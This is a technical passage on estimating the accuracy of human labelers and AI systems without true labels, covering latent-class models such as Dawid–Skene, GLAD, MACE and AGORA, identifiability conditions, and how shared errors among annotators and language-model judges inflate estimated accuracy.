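If V is positive, the prevalence is below one half and the minus sign applies. If V is negative, the plus sign does. The rest follows by substitution:

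d₁ = √((4 + V²)s₁₂s₁₃/s₂₃),

sensitivity = m₁ + (1 − π)d₁,

specificity = 1 − m₁ + πd₁.

Pepe and Janes (2005) derived this closed-form solution, in slightly different notation, in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. Their working paper has a plus sign inside the square root in the formula for prevalence, which would make the prevalence less than 0 or greater than 1. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) independently derived an equivalent formula with the correct sign in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*.

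Suppose a system and two labelers each label 2,200 of 10,000 items positive. The system shares 1,300 positives with each labeler, the labelers share 1,060 with each other, and all three share 886. The covariances are 0.13 − 0.22² = 0.0816 between the system and each labeler and 0.106 − 0.22² = 0.0576 between the labelers. The three-way average t is 0.029376, so V = 1.5 and the prevalence is 20%. The system's d is 0.85, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Each labeler has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. All three use the positive label equally often, so only the overlaps show that the system is more accurate.

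Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on V, but V can be understood as a measure of skewness. The expression (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) is the skewness of a yes-or-no variable, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. If positives are rare, the annotators' labels rise together far above their averages on a few items and fall slightly below them on the rest. V measures that imbalance. Under the model's assumption of conditional independence, all of it comes from the true labels.

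The formulas reproduced Pepe and Janes's numerical results on hearing-test data, but those results were far from the truth because the tests' errors were not independent. Pepe and Janes write in the published version of the paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

### Working with only two annotators

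Often a system can be compared with only one labeler. That makes two annotators, which leaves two more unknowns than their labels can determine, so the missing information has to come from another source.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, use a second population in place of a third annotator. They apply two tests to two groups with different prevalences and assume that each test has the same error rates in both groups. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and two prevalences. When prevalence rises from π₁ to π₂, a test's share of positive results rises by (π₂ − π₁)d, so the more accurate test shows the larger rise. The covariance between the tests within each group supplies the remaining information. If the prevalences are equal, neither test's share changes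 and the method fails. As before, a mirror-image solution fits equally well, and the user has to reject it by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In a school district in the southern United States, 3.2% of 555 people were positive on the Mantoux test and 4.1% on the Tine test. In a Missouri sanatorium, about 70% of 1,322 people were positive on each test. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%.

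Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the actual figures were 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close, but they put the two tests in the opposite order. The difference is well within the standard errors, so it doesn't count against the method, but it shows that good estimates of two error rates may not be good enough to rank the tests. The check isn't fully independent, since the confirmed cases came from the same published study as the sanatorium data. Hui and Walter also justify assuming conditional independence when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests in their example are skin tests.

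An application to criminal trials shows that an identifiable quantity can still be estimated very poorly. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the method to 411 American trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict, using burglary and auto theft as the two populations. The estimates suggested that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and that judges would have acquitted 1.2%. The estimated rate at which judges would convict innocent defendants was zero, but its standard error was 39.9 points, so the estimate is nearly uninformative. Spencer also doubts that error rates are constant, because cases differ in the strength of their evidence.

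The same doubt would apply to comparing a system and a labeler on, say, random posts and user-reported posts. The prevalence of abuse would differ, as the method requires, but reported posts might also be harder to judge.

Known labels are the other way to supply the missing information. Suppose a check against true labels shows that one labeler is right on 80% of items, and the system agrees with that labeler on 77%. In the symmetric case, dividing 0.54 (2 × 0.77 − 1) by 0.6 (2 × 0.80 − 1) gives 0.9, which corresponds to a system accuracy of 95%. In the general case, knowing one annotator's sensitivity and specificity reduces the five unknowns to three, which can be solved for using the three observed frequencies.

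*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) relied on known labels to combine the outputs of two language models. The models classified 35,278 code comments that appeared to mention the use of AI. For the type of programming task, they chose among seven labels, including one for false matches, and disagreed on a third of the comments. Two annotators with seven labels give only 48 independent frequencies, too few to determine the 90 unknown prevalences and confusion-matrix entries. The researchers used 400 human-labeled comments to set the starting values for these unknowns and added a prior that favored correct labels.

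On 100 other human-labeled comments, the combined labels for task type agreed with the human labels at 0.70 on AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Two human annotators had reached 0.76 before resolving their differences. The agreement is reasonable overall, but the totals for individual categories look less secure. Code enhancement made up 5% of the human-labeled comments with a clear task and 16% of the full collection, while bug fixing fell from 6.5% to 1.5%. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret the new shares as showing how programmers use AI. But the human-labeled comments were a random sample, apart from balancing two programming languages, so the differences more likely come from the models' errors or the way EM combined their labels. With two annotators, the estimated prevalences can drift away from a good starting point because the data constrain them so little.

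### More than two classes

For more classes, the main result is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which Allman and colleagues applied to latent-class models. Write each annotator's confusion matrix with one row for each true class. The *Kruskal rank* of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With r classes, all with nonzero prevalence, three conditionally independent annotators identify every confusion matrix and prevalence, apart from the names of the classes, if

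I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes, the right-hand side is 6 and no rank can exceed 2, so all three annotators must be informative, which agrees with Bonald and Combes's condition. With four classes, the right-hand side is 10 and the ranks can add up to 12, which leaves a little room for weaker annotators. Three annotators are enough for any number of classes if all three confusion matrices have full rank.

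The condition fails if one annotator treats two classes identically, for example by never distinguishing "offensive" from "hateful" posts. Two rows of that annotator's matrix are then the same, which reduces its Kruskal rank to 1. The other two ranks can add at most 2r, so the sum is at most 2r + 1, one less than required. Even if the annotator is excellent on every other class, only the other two annotators provide information for separating these two, which isn't enough.

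If there are more than three annotators, Allman and colleagues divide them into three groups and treat each group's combined answers as one label with more possible values. If there are r classes and each annotator can answer only yes or no, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 annotators are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. For four classes, five are enough. This guarantee is *generic*, meaning it holds for all parameter values except a set with zero volume, such as those where an annotator guesses. Real annotators are unlikely to match an exception exactly, but they can come close enough to make the estimates very unstable.

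A model can have more equations than unknowns and still lack a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four annotators who answer yes or no. The model has 14 unknowns, and the data supply 15 frequencies, each of which gives an equation. But the equations overlap. The frequencies that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the data equally well. The theorem also assumes that the number of classes is known.

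### How the errors shrink with more data

Quadrupling the number of items halves the error in the estimates of the annotators' accuracy, which is the usual statistical rate. Jaffe and colleagues prove that their estimate of prevalence improves at this rate, and note that no method could improve faster, because even an estimate made by counting true labels improves at the same rate.

The standard error shrinks at the same rate as items are added, with or without true labels, but it is larger without them. In the 68% and 77% example, the standard error of the system's estimated accuracy is about 0.5/√n for n items. With 1,000 items this is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points if evaluators knew the true labels. Matching that precision from agreement alone would take about five times as many items. The 15-point gap between the system and a labeler has a standard error of 2.7 points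 with 1,000 items, so their ranking is fairly secure. With 100 items the standard error is 8.4 points, which is too large for the ranking to be secure.

Weak labelers make the problem much harder. Bonald and Combes measure the difficulty for annotators who are better than chance by leaving out each one in turn and finding the largest value of √((2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)) among pairs of the rest. They call the smallest of these values a. To estimate accuracies to within ε, the number of items must grow roughly as 1/(a⁴ε²), whatever the method. With labelers at 80%, a is 0.6. At 60% it is 0.2, which multiplies the bound's main term by 81. A direct calculation for the example gives an increase of about 120 times. Missing labels also matter, because the formula relies on pairs. If each annotator labels a random half of the items, any two share a quarter of them, and the evaluator needs four times as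 many items.

For a general confusion matrix, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of items in each class. Zhang and colleagues proved that the squared error in one row of an annotator's matrix is inversely proportional to the number of items of that class the annotator labeled, and that no method can beat this rate. In a dataset of 10,000 items where a class makes up 1%, the estimate of an annotator's sensitivity to that class is based on about 100 items. Even if evaluators knew which 100 they were, the standard error for a sensitivity of 80% would be 4 percentage points.

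More items don't make the inferred label of any single item much more reliable once the model knows the annotators' accuracies well. That takes more annotators, or better ones. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, show that with many annotators the lowest achievable error rate shrinks exponentially. In the symmetric two-class case, each annotator contributes a factor of

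2√(p(1 − p)).

This factor is 0.80 for an annotator who is 80% accurate and 0.44 for one who is 95% accurate. In a large group, one annotator at 95% reduces the error about as much as four at 80%.

Gao and colleagues also prove that using estimated accuracies instead of the true ones doesn't reduce this exponential rate, as long as the estimates are accurate enough. Majority vote does worse when accuracies vary. If half the annotators are right on 90% of items and half on 60%, majority vote needs nearly 60% more annotators to reach the same very low error rate.

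## What do richer annotator models add, and do they beat majority vote?

The Dawid–Skene model makes several simplifications besides conditional independence. It gives each annotator one confusion matrix for all items, estimates each matrix separately, starts every item from the same class prevalences, and treats labels as unordered categories. Researchers have changed each of these. Some of the resulting models are more flexible, while others have fewer parameters and so need less data.

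### Items that differ in difficulty

GLAD, which stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", lets an annotator be more accurate on some items than on others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced it for images with two possible labels. The probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

σ(αⱼβᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

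Here αⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ > 0 measures how easy the item is. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative ability means the annotator tends to give the wrong label. An annotator with α = 2 is right on 88% of items with β = 1 but 62% of harder items with β = 0.25. With α = 4, the figures are 98% and 73%.

A simulation shows that leaving out the difficulty term can increase errors. Fifty people labeled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. Majority vote mislabeled 11.2% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. Whitehill and colleagues give the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but a vote among that many good labelers would almost never be wrong. The error rates make sense if the ratio was reversed, with about two good labelers among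 the fifty.

Dawid–Skene does badly here because it averages each labeler's accuracy over both kinds of image. A bad labeler is right on 77% of all images, so Dawid–Skene gives it a voting weight of 1.21, about a third of a good labeler's 3.66. On the hard images, the only ones labelers disagree on, the correct weights are 0.16 and 2.94, so a good labeler's vote should count about 18 times as much as a bad labeler's.

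GLAD still ranks annotators in the same order on every item. With two equally common classes, the log odds for a label are βᵢ times the difference between the total ability of the annotators who chose it and the total ability of those who didn't. An item's difficulty therefore affects how certain the model is, but not which label it chooses. The improvement comes from better estimates of ability, since a correct answer on an item that nobody gets wrong barely raises an annotator's score. GLAD can't solve the problem Gao and Zhou described, in which different annotators are good at different types of item.

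### Annotators who guess, and annotators with few labels

People who do small paid tasks online sometimes click through without reading. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a model built for this situation. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that on each item an annotator either gives the true label or guesses without regard to it. If annotator j has competence θⱼ and chooses label l with probability ξⱼ(l) when guessing, then on an item of class k the probability of label l is

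θⱼ · 1[l = k] + (1 − θⱼ)ξⱼ(l).

With K classes, MACE uses K numbers per annotator instead of the K(K − 1) in a full confusion matrix, but it can't represent a careful annotator who regularly confuses two particular classes. An annotator's accuracy can also be higher than their competence, because random picks are sometimes right. In a two-class task, an annotator with competence 0.6 who otherwise picks at random is right on 80% of items.

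On three crowdsourced language datasets, MACE matched or slightly beat majority vote. It labeled 93% of items correctly, against 90% for majority vote, when workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and 94% against 93% when they judged the order of events. Both methods reached 99% on a word-sense task, where nearly all the workers were right nearly all the time. Hovy and colleagues also compared MACE's estimate of each worker's competence with the worker's accuracy against expert labels. With a prior that favored competences near 0 or 1, the correlation was about 0.9 on all three datasets. Without that prior, the correlation on the word-sense task was 0.44.

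Hierarchical models handle scarce data differently, by using what the other annotators' labels show about annotators in general. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, describe a hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene in which each annotator's tendencies come from a distribution that all annotators share:

βⱼ(k, l) ~ Normal(ζ(k, l), Ω(k, l)).

Exponentiating the values βⱼ(k, l) for a class k and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives row k of annotator j's confusion matrix. The mean ζ describes a typical annotator, Ω describes how much annotators vary, and the model estimates both from the data. With this approach, called *partial pooling*, the estimate for an annotator with few labels is close to the average, while the estimate for one with many labels depends mostly on those labels.

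Pooling pulls a system's estimated accuracy toward that of its labelers. Suppose the labelers typically label 80% of positive items correctly, with a standard deviation across labelers of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and a system labels 80 of 84 positive items correctly, a sensitivity of 95%. Even if the evaluator knew the true labels, a model that pooled the system with the labelers would estimate the system's sensitivity at about 90%. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 94%. Pooling therefore raises the amount of evidence needed to conclude that a system is better than people, which may be sensible caution. But it assumes that the system belongs to the same population as the labelers, and an AI system may not.

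Paun and colleagues found that a similar assumption failed for human annotators in Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what phrases in a text refer to. A few skilled players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest, so one bell-shaped distribution described neither group well. Ordinary Dawid–Skene was right on 94% of items, the hierarchical version on 89%, and majority vote on 88%.

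### Training a classifier at the same time

All of these models use only the labels, although the items themselves also contain evidence. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, wanted to train a classifier to recognize cancer in medical images when radiologists disagreed and only a biopsy could settle the question. They replaced the single prevalence in Dawid–Skene with a probability that depends on measured features of each image. If xᵢ contains the features of item i and w their weights, that probability is σ(w·xᵢ). Once the annotators' labels are included, the log odds that the item is positive are

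w·xᵢ + c + Σⱼ yᵢⱼ[logit(sensitivityⱼ) + logit(specificityⱼ)],

where yᵢⱼ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and c is the same for every item. The classifier's output is added to the total like another vote. The EM algorithm uses the resulting probabilities both to update each annotator's error rates and to retrain the classifier.

Raykar and colleagues compared their method with majority vote on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two of them experts and three only slightly better than chance. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The classifier reached 0.913 with their method, 0.882 when trained on majority votes, and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. Estimating the labels and training the classifier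 together also helped. In another comparison, this joint training scored 0.905, against 0.884 when the classifier was trained after the labels had been settled.

With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the classifier's AUC was 0.879, against 0.828 with majority votes. The inferred labels had an AUC of 0.944, against 0.937 for majority votes, a difference too small to mean much with so few lesions.

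A classifier trained inside the annotator model can't also be the system under test. Its output helps determine the inferred labels, so scoring it against those labels would be circular.

### Ordered ratings

Many evaluations ask for a rating, such as 1 to 5, instead of a category. Dawid–Skene ignores the order, so it has to learn separately that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. The *graded-response model*, which comes from educational testing, places every item on one continuous scale of quality. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses it to combine ratings from language-model judges, meaning models that rate the output of other systems. The probability that judge j gives item i a rating of at least k is

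σ(αⱼuᵢ − bⱼₖ).

Here uᵢ is the item's quality, αⱼ is how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the thresholds bⱼₖ are high for a severe judge and low for a lenient one. On a five-point scale, each judge has five parameters, while a confusion matrix has 20 free entries. A judge's influence on the combined rating grows roughly with the square of αⱼ, and a prior pushes αⱼ toward zero for judges whose ratings carry little information.

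The graded-response model has no true class, so it doesn't estimate what percentage of anyone's answers are correct. It can show that one judge follows the shared scale more closely than another, which is a weaker claim than that one is more accurate.

### Comparisons on crowdsourced labels

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on five datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for four of the methods on the four datasets with categorical labels. "One accuracy each" is a one-coin model.

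| Dataset | Majority vote | One accuracy each | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_Product | 89.66 | 92.80 | 93.66 | 92.20 |
| D_PosSent | 93.31 | 95.10 | 96.00 | 95.20 |
| S_Rel | 54.19 | 48.21 | 61.30 | 53.59 |
| S_Adult | 36.04 | 35.34 | 36.05 | 36.47 |

Dawid–Skene clearly beat majority vote on three datasets and tied on the fourth. On D_Product, workers decided whether two listings described the same product. Most pairs didn't match, so accuracy understates Dawid–Skene's advantage there. F1 for finding the matching pairs rose from 59% with majority vote to 72% with Dawid–Skene. Workers easily rejected different products, because one visible difference was enough, but they often missed true matches. Dawid–Skene can represent this imbalance because it models each worker with a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy.

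GLAD's difficulty term brought no consistent benefit, and GLAD took about 15 minutes to fit on D_Product, compared with less than two seconds for Dawid–Skene. Some weighted methods did worse than majority vote. On S_Rel, the model with one accuracy per annotator scored 6 points lower than majority vote, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that low-quality workers were the cause. In the fifth dataset, workers gave numbers instead of categories, and the plain average had the lowest mean error, at 12.0. The best weighted method, a numerical version of Raykar's model, had an error of 12.2, and the other two had errors of 13.9 and 16.4.

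Paun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. On the sentence task that Hovy and colleagues used, majority vote was right on 90% of items, Dawid–Skene on 92%, and MACE and the hierarchical model on 93%. The 2-point gain for Dawid–Skene was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, majority vote and the models performed almost equally well.

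The Phrase Detectives data showed a bigger difference, mainly in the less common categories. F1 averaged equally over the four categories was 0.87 for Dawid–Skene and 0.73 for majority vote. Some players who admitted to cheating had chosen the most common category almost every time. About half of them were right on more than 55% of their items, so accuracy alone did not identify them. Dawid–Skene gives such players no influence because the rows of each player's confusion matrix are all alike, whereas majority vote counts each of their labels fully.

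These results relied on the annotators' labels and also on a few items with known labels, for example five per class, which Paun and colleagues used to match each latent class to a real one.

### Panels of language-model judges

Ahn tested AGORA on three datasets with human ratings. SummEval has 1,600 news summaries rated by three experts, Topical-Chat has 360 chat responses, and WMT22 has 19,725 translated passages. The five judges on the main panel were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four mostly weaker open-weight models. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the combined ratings and the human ratings, where 1 means that both rank the items in the same order. The rows for 50 items give averages over 50 random samples.

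| Items rated | Mean | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, all | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| WMT22, all | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| WMT22, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

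On the full SummEval set of 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene and AGORA are level, and both are well ahead of the mean. With 50 summaries, Dawid–Skene loses almost all of that lead, while AGORA keeps most of it. The likely reason is that Dawid–Skene has too many parameters to estimate from such a small sample. The share of cells in the judges' confusion matrices based on fewer than five ratings rises from a quarter on the full set to 86% with 50 summaries. The mean has no parameters to estimate, so a small sample doesn't hurt it.

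The comparison may be slightly unfair to Dawid–Skene, because Ahn ran only 10 rounds of EM, which can be too few for the estimates to settle, as the earlier example showed. More rounds would not make up for the lack of data in a sample of 50, but they might change the close results on the full sets.

Choosing good judges mattered about as much as weighting them well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 0.531 on SummEval and 0.700 on Topical-Chat. Averaging it with the other four judges gave worse results, while combining them with AGORA gave better ones. But Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model outside the panel, scored 0.566 alone on SummEval, more than AGORA got from all five judges. When Ahn used a separate set of human ratings to pick the five best judges, AGORA beat Gemma alone by between 0.015 and 0.046.

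### When weighting helps

The main panel was uneven by design, which favors weighting. On 30 panels of five judges drawn at random from 14 models, AGORA's average lead over the mean with 50 items was only 0.008 on SummEval, 0.003 on Topical-Chat and zero on WMT22. Dawid–Skene was behind the mean on all three datasets with 50 items and roughly level with it at 200.

If annotators are equally accurate, estimating weights can only add noise. With all 14 models on one panel, AGORA scored 0.577 on SummEval and the mean scored 0.572. Estimating weights helps when some annotators are much worse than others. When Ahn added up to eight judges that rated at random, the mean's score on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene's fell from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

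Evaluators can check for unevenness before they collect human labels. Ahn calculates each judge's average correlation with the other judges, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Over 60 random panels, AGORA's gain over the plain mean correlated with this statistic at 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. But the statistic measures uneven agreement, which reflects uneven quality only if the judges don't share errors. Ahn also tested CARE, which allows for influences common to several judges. It scored 0.544 on the full SummEval set.

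The annotators also need to have labeled many of the same items. In the Phrase Detectives data, half of the players labeled 13 items or fewer, and the data were too sparse for Paun and colleagues to fit any model with item difficulty. A panel of language models avoids this problem because every model can label every item. More labels per item help every method at first but eventually add little. On D_PosSent, which had 20 labels per item, Zheng and colleagues found large improvements up to about 10 labels and very little after that.

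### Human references and estimates of accuracy

Most of these comparisons treat human or expert labels as the truth, so they can't show that a method is more accurate than the people who provided them. AGORA's weights were also compared with human ratings. The weights had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each judge matched those ratings, which shows that they can identify the judges that rate most like people, but not that those judges are more accurate than people.

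Whitehill and colleagues compared GLAD with majority vote in two experiments, one scored against expert labels and the other against known truth. In the first, workers labeled 160 photographs of smiles as genuine or social. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, and majority vote did so on 71.9%. But the task is difficult even for certified experts, so some of GLAD's mismatches could be the experts' mistakes. In the second, workers judged the sex of 100 computer-generated creatures called Greebles, whose sex was set when the images were made. GLAD beat majority vote at every number of labels from two to eight. Raykar's biopsy results are also independent of the labelers. The Greeble and biopsy tests are stronger evidence that the models can improve on a vote, but none of these experiments included an AI system as an annotator to test whether it was more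 accurate than the people.

Without independent true labels, the same result can support opposite conclusions. For *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter took 45 words and about 1,000 sentences containing each, and collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels per sentence. They then used Dawid–Skene to infer which dictionary sense the word had in each sentence. Trained student annotators had already labeled most of the sentences, and their labels matched the crowd's majority vote more often than the model's answer. Majority vote would therefore have looked more accurate if the students' labels had been treated as the truth. Passonneau and Carpenter still preferred the model, partly because earlier research had found such models better than voting, and partly because they estimated that a student's label was no more informative than a crowd worker's.

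For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave its answer a probability above 99% on more than 80% of the sentences. That confidence comes from multiplying up to 25 votes together as if they were independent, so it isn't separate evidence that the model was right.

Even a method that recovers the true labels well can estimate the annotators' accuracy badly. In the earlier example with one system and two labelers, the labels were final after three rounds of EM, but the system's estimated accuracy was still 88.8% instead of 95%. The labels depend only on which side of a vote has more weight, so many different sets of accuracies give the same labels.

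A high correlation can hide this kind of error. Paun and colleagues report that Dawid–Skene's estimates of the workers' accuracy on the sentence task correlated at 0.89 with their measured accuracy, compared with 0.78 for estimates from majority vote. But if a model overstated every worker's accuracy by 10 points, the correlation would still be perfect. The correlation across 164 workers could also stay high if the estimate for just one of them were wrong, which matters because a claim about an AI system concerns one annotator. Item difficulty adds uncertainty, because a high score may mean either that the annotator is good or that the items were easy. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a model that includes difficulty therefore gives wider margins of error for each annotator's accuracy.

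Raykar and colleagues compared estimated sensitivities and specificities with the true values, and their method came much closer than majority vote. But the radiologists in that test were simulated to make mistakes independently. They acknowledge that real radiologists' labels are correlated even among cases with the same true label, for example because almost everyone recognizes an advanced cancer.

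## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes, and can the data show it?

Radiologists who all recognize an advanced cancer may all miss an early one. *Shared errors* are mistakes that annotators make together more often than conditional independence allows. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, gives the example of clinicians who sort patients into two groups by a characteristic that varies continuously. Patients near the cutoff are the hardest to classify, and clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same ones. Similarly, two laboratory tests for the same substance both tend to miss patients who have little of it.

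The Dawid–Skene model has only one explanation for agreement beyond chance, which is that the annotators are tracking the true label. It therefore treats the extra matches that come from shared errors as evidence of accuracy. In the symmetric two-class case, shared errors add a term to the earlier formula for c₁₂, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4k₁₂,

where k₁₂ is the share of items that both annotators get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong by coincidence, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The model leaves out the last term, so shared errors distort its estimates of accuracy.

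Shared errors can make an ordinary system look superior or hide a superior one, depending on which annotators share them. Suppose a system and two labelers are each right on 80% of items. The labelers' errors are independent of each other, so both are wrong on 4% of items, but the system and each labeler are both wrong on 8%. The model correctly estimates the labelers' accuracy at 80% but overestimates the system's at 93%. Now suppose the system is right on 95% of items, with independent errors, while the labelers are still right on 80% but share half of their mistakes, so both are wrong on 10% of items. The model then estimates the system's accuracy at 85% and each labeler's at 89%.

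Torrance found similar effects in simulations with three or four observers. The model underestimated the error rates of observers who shared errors and overestimated those of independent observers. When fewer than half of the people had the disease, it usually overestimated the prevalence. Torrance considers the method most dangerous when a disease is rare and false positives are common, as in many screening programs.

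### One dataset, two verdicts

The same labels can support opposite conclusions about whether a system is better than its labelers. Suppose a system and two labelers, A and B, answer a two-class question about many items. All three agree on 61% of items, A alone differs on 16%, B alone on another 16%, and the system alone on 7%. These figures give the same agreement rates as the earlier example, 68% between the labelers and 77% between the system and each labeler. If errors were independent, the system would be 95% accurate and each labeler 80%.

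But suppose unanimous labels are always right, and the system is right half the time when it agrees with only one labeler and always wrong when it disagrees with both. The table compares the two accounts.

| Pattern of labels | Share of items | System right, if errors are independent | System right, if it shares the labelers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 61% | 60.8% | 61% |
| A stands alone | 16% | 15.2% | 8% |
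| B stands alone | 16% | 15.2% | 8% |
| System stands alone | 7% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 95% | 77% |

In the second account, each labeler is right on 84% of items, so the system is 7 points worse than the labelers instead of 15 points better. Both accounts predict exactly the same labels, so collecting more labels could never show which account is true.

The second account may seem contrived because the labelers are never both wrong, although independent errors would make them both wrong on 2.6% of items. But the same pattern of labels can arise when they do make joint mistakes. If each labeler is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of items. Suppose the system repeats all of these joint mistakes and half of the mistakes that only one labeler makes, and is also wrong on the 7% of items where it disagrees with both labelers. It is then right on only 73%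 of items, roughly what one might expect of a mediocre system that had learned from these two people.

### Three hearing tests

Pepe and Janes could compare the model's answers with the truth because they had a gold-standard measurement of whether each of 666 subjects had a hearing impairment, along with each subject's results on three hearing tests. The model used only the test results. The table groups the subjects by how many tests were positive.

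| Positive tests | Subjects | Impaired, according to the model | Actually impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 207 | 99% | 63% |
| 2 | 152 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 145 | 16% | 30% |
| 0 | 162 | 1% | 23% |

The model assigns near-certain probabilities to the subjects on whom all three tests agree, and those probabilities are badly wrong. If the tests had the same sensitivities and specificities but independent errors, all three would agree on about 194 subjects and be wrong on about 39 of them. They actually agreed on 369 and were wrong on 114 of them. The additional agreement raised the model's estimates of the tests' accuracy.

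| Test | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | Specificity: model | Specificity: true | Accuracy: model | Accuracy: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% | 85.5% | 62.6% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% | 81.1% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% | 80.1% | 58.3% |

The model overestimates every accuracy by 18 to 23 points. It also ranks test 1 above test 2, although test 2 is slightly more accurate. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the true difference is only five subjects out of 666. But the model put test 1 more than 4 points ahead, and a user could not have told from the test results that this lead was false.

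For these data, the inferred labels are the same as the majority vote of the three tests. The model's probabilities imply that about 92% of these labels are right, but only 63% are, which is no more than test 2 gets right alone.

Pepe and Janes knew the true labels, so they could test conditional independence directly, and the data clearly rejected it. Without those labels they could not have tested it, because three tests leave no degrees of freedom for checking the model. The fitted model exactly reproduced the number of subjects with each combination of results, even though it was wrong by about 20 points.

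### How often language models make the same mistakes

Hearing tests might be an unusually bad case. Several research groups have measured how often language models' errors coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

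Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Better models therefore may not make conditional independence more realistic.

Some wrong answers are tempting, so two models can choose the same one without having much in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. To allow for tempting answers, they estimated how often each pair of models would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on the two models' error rates and how often other models' wrong answers coincided. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average pair scored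 about 0.14 for shared wrong answers.

Tieman and Markou also measured how different the models' ordinary writing was by checking how much better two models' texts compressed together than separately. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failures and the most different pairs 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models might remove about half of the excess.

Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent annotators would be worth as much as a given panel. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

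n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas with independent errors they would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, with figures of 3.36 and 2.89 on two further datasets.

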